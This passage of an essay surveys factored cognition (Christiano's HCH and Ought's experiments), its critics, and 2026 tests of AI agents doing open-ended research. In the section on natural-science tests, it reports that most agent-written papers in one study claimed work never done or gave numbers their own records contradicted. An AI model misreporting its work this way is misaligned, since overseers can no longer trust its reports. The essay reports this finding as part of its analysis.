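Zero Energy had no planned route, but AISI could still tell when a model had reached the goal. The generality claim, that enough parts would give general competence, also covers questions nobody has set and answers nobody can easily check. Its most ambitious version comes from AI safety research, where Paul Christiano proposed that a large enough group of people could answer almost any hard question, even if each person did one small piece of the work and never saw the rest. The nonprofit Ought then tested parts of this idea with human participants.

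### A question divided among many workers

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines its subject as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Suppose a town asks whether it should repair its old bridge or replace it. The first worker has 15 minutes, which is far too little to find out, but she can write down smaller questions, such as what a repair would cost and how long a repaired bridge would last. Each question goes to a new worker who knows nothing else about the case. The worker asked about cost might ask another how much of the steel has rusted, and someone further down might only have to read a number off page 12 of an inspection report. The workers then pass their answers back up, and the first worker compares two totals.

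Christiano called the idealised version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The name refers to itself because a person in HCH answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom can call on the same kind of help.

Such a tree grows quickly. If every worker asks ten questions and the tree has five levels below the first worker, it needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people. At 15 minutes each, they do about 28,000 hours of work, or 14 years for one person working full time. If they work in parallel, the answer could be ready in an afternoon.

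Ought presented the project in 2018 as work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People can inspect a 15-minute piece of reasoning more easily than the judgement of a machine smarter than they are. Since nobody could consult 111,111 people about every question, Christiano planned to train a model to imitate the answers of a small tree, replace the workers with copies of that model, and train the next model on the new tree's better answers.

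In one sense, the hypothesis is trivially true. Turing's person with squared paper can carry out any computation one small operation at a time, and so could a crowd of such people. But the competence would then lie in the program they followed, which someone would have had to write. The interesting claim is that ordinary workers with no master program can work out for themselves how to divide the question.

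Christiano's *Capability Amplification* (2016) describes how this could fail. It defines an obstruction as a division of all possible levels of ability into a lower and a higher group, such that no organisation of workers from the lower group ever performs at the higher level. For example, a group of people who can't read doesn't become able to read by hiring more people who can't. If there is no obstruction above the level of an ordinary educated person, a big enough tree can reach any level. Nobody has proved that no such obstruction exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

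### What Ought found

Ought's best-documented experiment tested people's ability to check answers, which is easier than producing them. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a January 2020 technical report, Ought's researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. If a claim is false, at least one participant should find a step in the argument for it unsound.

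This worked for some arguments, and participants picked out implausible steps in the case for a false claim. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Disagreement matters so much because errors accumulate across steps. By the formula pⁿ, participants who wrongly reject a valid step 10% of the time will reject at least one step in 41% of valid five-step arguments.

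Ought expected larger trees, other kinds of evidence and better instructions to help. That seems plausible, since film reviews are full of irony and a quotation is easy to misread on its own. But the experiment provides little evidence about the central hypothesis, because the researchers divided the arguments and no participant had to find a good way to do it.

A failure at this scale wouldn't refute the hypothesis either. Its defenders never expected a few dozen people to solve a problem that might need 100,000. They hoped to store answers for reuse and eventually to have machines do much of the work of dividing up problems. This is a fair defence, but it also means experiments with people were never likely to settle whether the hypothesis is true.

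### Understanding that sits in one mind

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubted that one could combine many safe, limited minds into a much more capable one and keep it safe. One difficulty is that some understanding may have to build up inside a single mind.

For example, a student who has spent six months on an advanced textbook may see at once that a lemma from chapter 3 applies to a hard exercise at the end. The student doesn't have to search for the lemma, because the exercise resembles something familiar and brings it to mind. Suppose the exercise went instead to a tree of workers who had never opened the book and had 15 minutes each. They could look up anything they thought to ask for, but a worker who didn't know the lemma existed couldn't ask the question that would retrieve it.

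The reply is that the tree can also do what the student does, only more slowly. One worker can ask whether anything in the book resembles the exercise, and 500 others can each compare the exercise with one page. That takes 125 hours of work to find one resemblance, but cost is no objection in principle, and copies of a model are much cheaper than people. The comparison is the weak point, because a worker who has read only page 87 may not recognise a resemblance that depends on the previous 86 pages. The tree could supply summaries of those pages, but the reply then depends on whether short messages can convey the understanding a student builds over six months.

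A second objection is that dividing a problem well may take the competence the scheme is meant to explain. If the first worker doesn't think to ask what it costs the town to close the road for a year, every later answer can be correct and the recommendation still wrong. Leibniz made the same objection to Descartes. Asking another worker how best to divide the question doesn't remove the problem, because that worker also has to divide a question, and eventually someone has to make a good division unaided. Factored cognition therefore requires that good division consist of small judgements an ordinary worker can make, which may be true but doesn't depend on the number of workers.

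The success of language models since 2018 is weaker evidence for the scheme than it seems. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual reasoning steps, from outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results. Reinforcement learning on final answers is outcome-based. Models trained this way have access to their whole chain of reasoning and work out their own ways of dividing a problem, which nobody has to understand. MAKER's million moves followed Christiano's restrictions much more closely, but its designers supplied the method.

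### Chains of steps and towers of concepts

The same disagreement came back on internet forums once reasoning models appeared. Optimists argued that a model has to learn many small algorithms, such as addition or bracket matching, to predict text well. In their view, a long chain of thought can combine these algorithms in countless ways and also serves as working memory. Reinforcement learning keeps the combinations that succeed, so it can gradually discover increasingly advanced algorithms for any task whose results are easy to check. They added that evolution produced the human brain by trial and error, so this kind of blind search has worked at least once.

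Critics answer that people devised all the large-scale learning methods now in use, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, by experimenting and puzzling over the results. They also object that the optimists' small algorithms are the wrong starting point. A child learns addition, then multiplication, which depends on it, then the distributive law, which depends on both. Humanity took thousands of years to develop such concepts, and language models received them in their training data. In the critics' view, finding new connections between existing concepts is a different achievement from developing a new concept that builds on them.

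*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a post written when those models were new, develops this into three types of reasoning. Type A is any reasoning whose steps depend on earlier ones. Type B is the part of Type A whose results are hard to verify, such as deciding which research field to enter. Type C, which the post treats as part of Type B, is deriving a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about. The post's example is dietary fibre, a term that groups many different molecules because the grouping is useful in nutrition. Someone could know a great deal about each molecule without thinking to group them.

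A puzzle in the post shows how hard it can be to tell a new concept from a combination of familiar steps. Seven cards, each with a number, lie in a circle. Four cards in a row each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three don't. One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. It helps to label each card S or D, for same or different neighbours, and language models did so. These labels could be called a small new concept, but the author thinks they might not count as one, because the models had seen the technique of labelling millions of times.

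Concepts matter so much because a single concept can stand in for many steps. Suppose a line of proof uses a concept that rests on ten simpler ones, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. Written out in full, the line would include a million of the simplest ideas. This is why a person who can hold only a few steps in mind can do research that depends on thousands, and why a model that produces an elegant two-line proof may, as the post puts it, have inherited 99% of the work.

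The arithmetic is the same as for the tree of workers, which suggests a reply for the optimists. If a concept is a branch of the tree whose answer someone has stored under a name, then a system that stores its useful results can build a tower too. Abdulsalam and colleagues' small transformer did something like this when it turned sequences of letter rules into shortcuts and reused them. But a shortcut only abbreviates an existing path, and there are far more possible groupings of molecules than anyone could store, so something has to determine which ones are worth storing. Dietary fibre was worth naming because of questions about digestion, which are not part of the chemistry. The critics' objection is really about this selection, which is the same problem as choosing among valid steps, but with even more options.

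The post also made a forecast, part of which has aged badly. It estimated that o3 and DeepSeek could manage about four consecutive steps, on a scale with admittedly made-up numbers, and guessed that AI as capable as people was perhaps 15 years away. But it allowed that sequential reasoning might turn out to be "a single trick" that took models from 4 steps to 1,000 within two years. Judging by the machine-found proofs of open conjectures, this is close to what happened for type A reasoning. Whether those proofs contain type C reasoning will be clearer once mathematicians have absorbed them. If other people start using a concept from one of the proofs in their own work, that would be strong evidence against the critics.

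### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, had a more general reason to distrust extrapolation. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term for the mistake of treating early success at a limited task as a first step towards the whole goal, without knowing that one leads to the other. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

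A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon does gain height, and so does a rocket programme at first. Early gains therefore look alike whether or not the method can reach the goal. They become informative only once they pass the point where a dead-end method would have stopped.

Machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, provides a test. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach, using the sentence "The box was in the pen." To determine that "pen" means a child's playpen, a machine would need information about the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and he thought it absurd to hope that anyone could supply all such knowledge. Language models now translate sentences like this without trouble. Bar-Hillel was wrong that the goal was out of reach, but largely right that the methods of his time would not lead there. The systems that succeeded were trained on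 enormous amounts of text and did not grow out of the earlier hand-written rules.

Mathematics since 2021 is a harder case for Dreyfus. Cobbe and colleagues' best system wrote out its steps and still solved only about 55% of their school word problems. A critic could reasonably have said that this method would never lead to advanced mathematics. Five years later, systems of the same broad family, still predicting tokens and writing out steps, had proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Researchers made important additions, above all reinforcement learning, but in this field they built on the early approach and did not have to start again.

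Success with proofs doesn't by itself carry over to other fields. A proof has a definite end, and a program can check whether a system has reached it. Inferring from the proofs that AI systems will soon choose research directions well is a new extrapolation, and Dreyfus's question applies to it again.

### Work without an answer key

Newsroom America reports that AI models did poorly on some tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article says this is probably because reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

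OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the same division of labour in the company's own research. It reports that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

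The company published figures in November, in a sequel subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The inference result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that models are strong wherever results are checkable, since one can test inference code for correctness and speed.

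In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. He reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate and calculates that it is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio is 33 when he compares estimates for the same model, which is a fairer comparison. He acknowledges that part of the difference may also come from real tasks that were impossible to begin with.

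If the agent's success rate does fall to 80% at roughly 12 minutes, length is not the main reason these tasks are hard. An agent that fails at a constant rate per minute and completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of 52-minute tasks. An agent that falls to 80% at 12 minutes must be failing many short tasks, presumably because of what they require.

*Shadow evaluations* give the closest view of where agents go wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling a chatbot's personality and one about detecting failures in a type of neural network. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work.

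The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The first paper's highest mark was for originality, at 3 out of 4. Both agents had proposed directions close to the ones the human researchers took, but discarded them based on small datasets they had assembled by hand. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again, although they had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

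Two papers are a very small sample, and a grader who knows a machine wrote the paper and prefers a different approach may be harsh. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the set-up probably didn't cause them. Both models are older than the best ones of December 2026.

Agents don't seem to fail at a task just because it is long and messy. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that developed a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The job involves many awkward steps, but it is easy to check whether the app is in the store.

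Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, conclude that there is "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes the shadow evaluations, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped run, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation. The gap can also grow while performance on both kinds of task improves, if one improves faster.

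Evidence on the other side comes from a separate METR report, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This shows that a research organisation can gain a great deal from agents, but since Anthropic's researchers were there to supply the judgement, it doesn't show that the agents supply it.

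Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Choosing the next experiment and choosing a research question could easily be different skills.

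### A limit of composition or a lack of feedback?

The gap could have two causes. Open-ended work may require something that no combination of a model's existing steps can provide, such as new concepts. Or the existing steps may be enough, but models may never have had the feedback needed to learn how to combine them. If the second explanation is right, the gap is not an argument against composition.

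Two recent tests in the natural sciences set agents different tasks, so their results are hard to compare directly. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 100 research problems, each with a working starter solution, a score to improve and up to 12 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, on average within the first two hours. The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, which is a plain case of composition. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers in directions suggested by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.

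The contrast supports the feedback explanation, since an agent that can measure its progress gains little by making it up. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A paper has to satisfy every condition at once, whereas any improvement raises a score, and REE's starter solutions had already defined the problem.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that had a measurable goal but required a new idea. Agents had to discover a training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This shortfall, despite the feedback, is consistent with the weak transfer to new operations in smaller experiments.

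This is the best evidence for a real limit, but it rests on a single technique. The comparison is also a harder test than it looks, because the researchers chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Many efforts to improve training methods fail, so 15% of the gain might be a good result compared with a typical attempt.

| Test | Could agents measure their progress? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xuan | Yes, by a score | Best two agents beat the expert solution on 81% and 86% of problems |
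| Owen and Bye | Yes, by experiment | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
| Welleck | No single score | No paper out of 135 met every condition |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Only through AI reviews | The original authors rejected both papers |

The last row complicates the feedback explanation in another way. Kirgis and colleagues' agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders found later, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They failed to use the feedback well, much as Gemini 3 kept clicking after noticing that it was going in circles. A defender of the feedback explanation would say that models could learn to use such feedback too, if developers rewarded them for abandoning a failing plan on day two of a six-day project. But Yuan and colleagues could use 500,000 short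 problems, whereas each example of this kind would take six days.

People also get little feedback on long projects. A scientist may finish a few dozen substantial projects in a career, and often learns only years later which of them mattered. Many scientists still develop good judgement, with help from teachers and colleagues. So a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation unless it means too little feedback for current training methods. That would be a limit on how efficiently models learn, and it would leave open whether composing simple steps could produce general competence once models had learned enough.

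Factored evaluation was an attempt to make open-ended tasks verifiable. If many small checks could reliably judge a research plan, developers could reward good plans as they now reward right answers. Ought's work on film reviews and METR's work on philosophical arguments both suggest that the checks are still too unreliable for this. Ordinary progress would help more with the checks than with any other part of the problem, because a judge can recognise a good plan without being able to invent one.

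A controlled experiment could show better than any of these tests whether models fail because they lack feedback or because they cannot build new concepts. Researchers could train a model on mathematics with one useful concept removed, along with everything that depends on it, then reward the model for short proofs of theorems whose proofs are long and awkward without that concept. The feedback would be plentiful and exact. If the model developed the missing concept, or another that shortened the proofs in a similar way, lack of feedback would be the more likely reason for failures elsewhere. If it kept producing long, correct proofs however much it practiced, the concept-building objection would be right about models of that kind.
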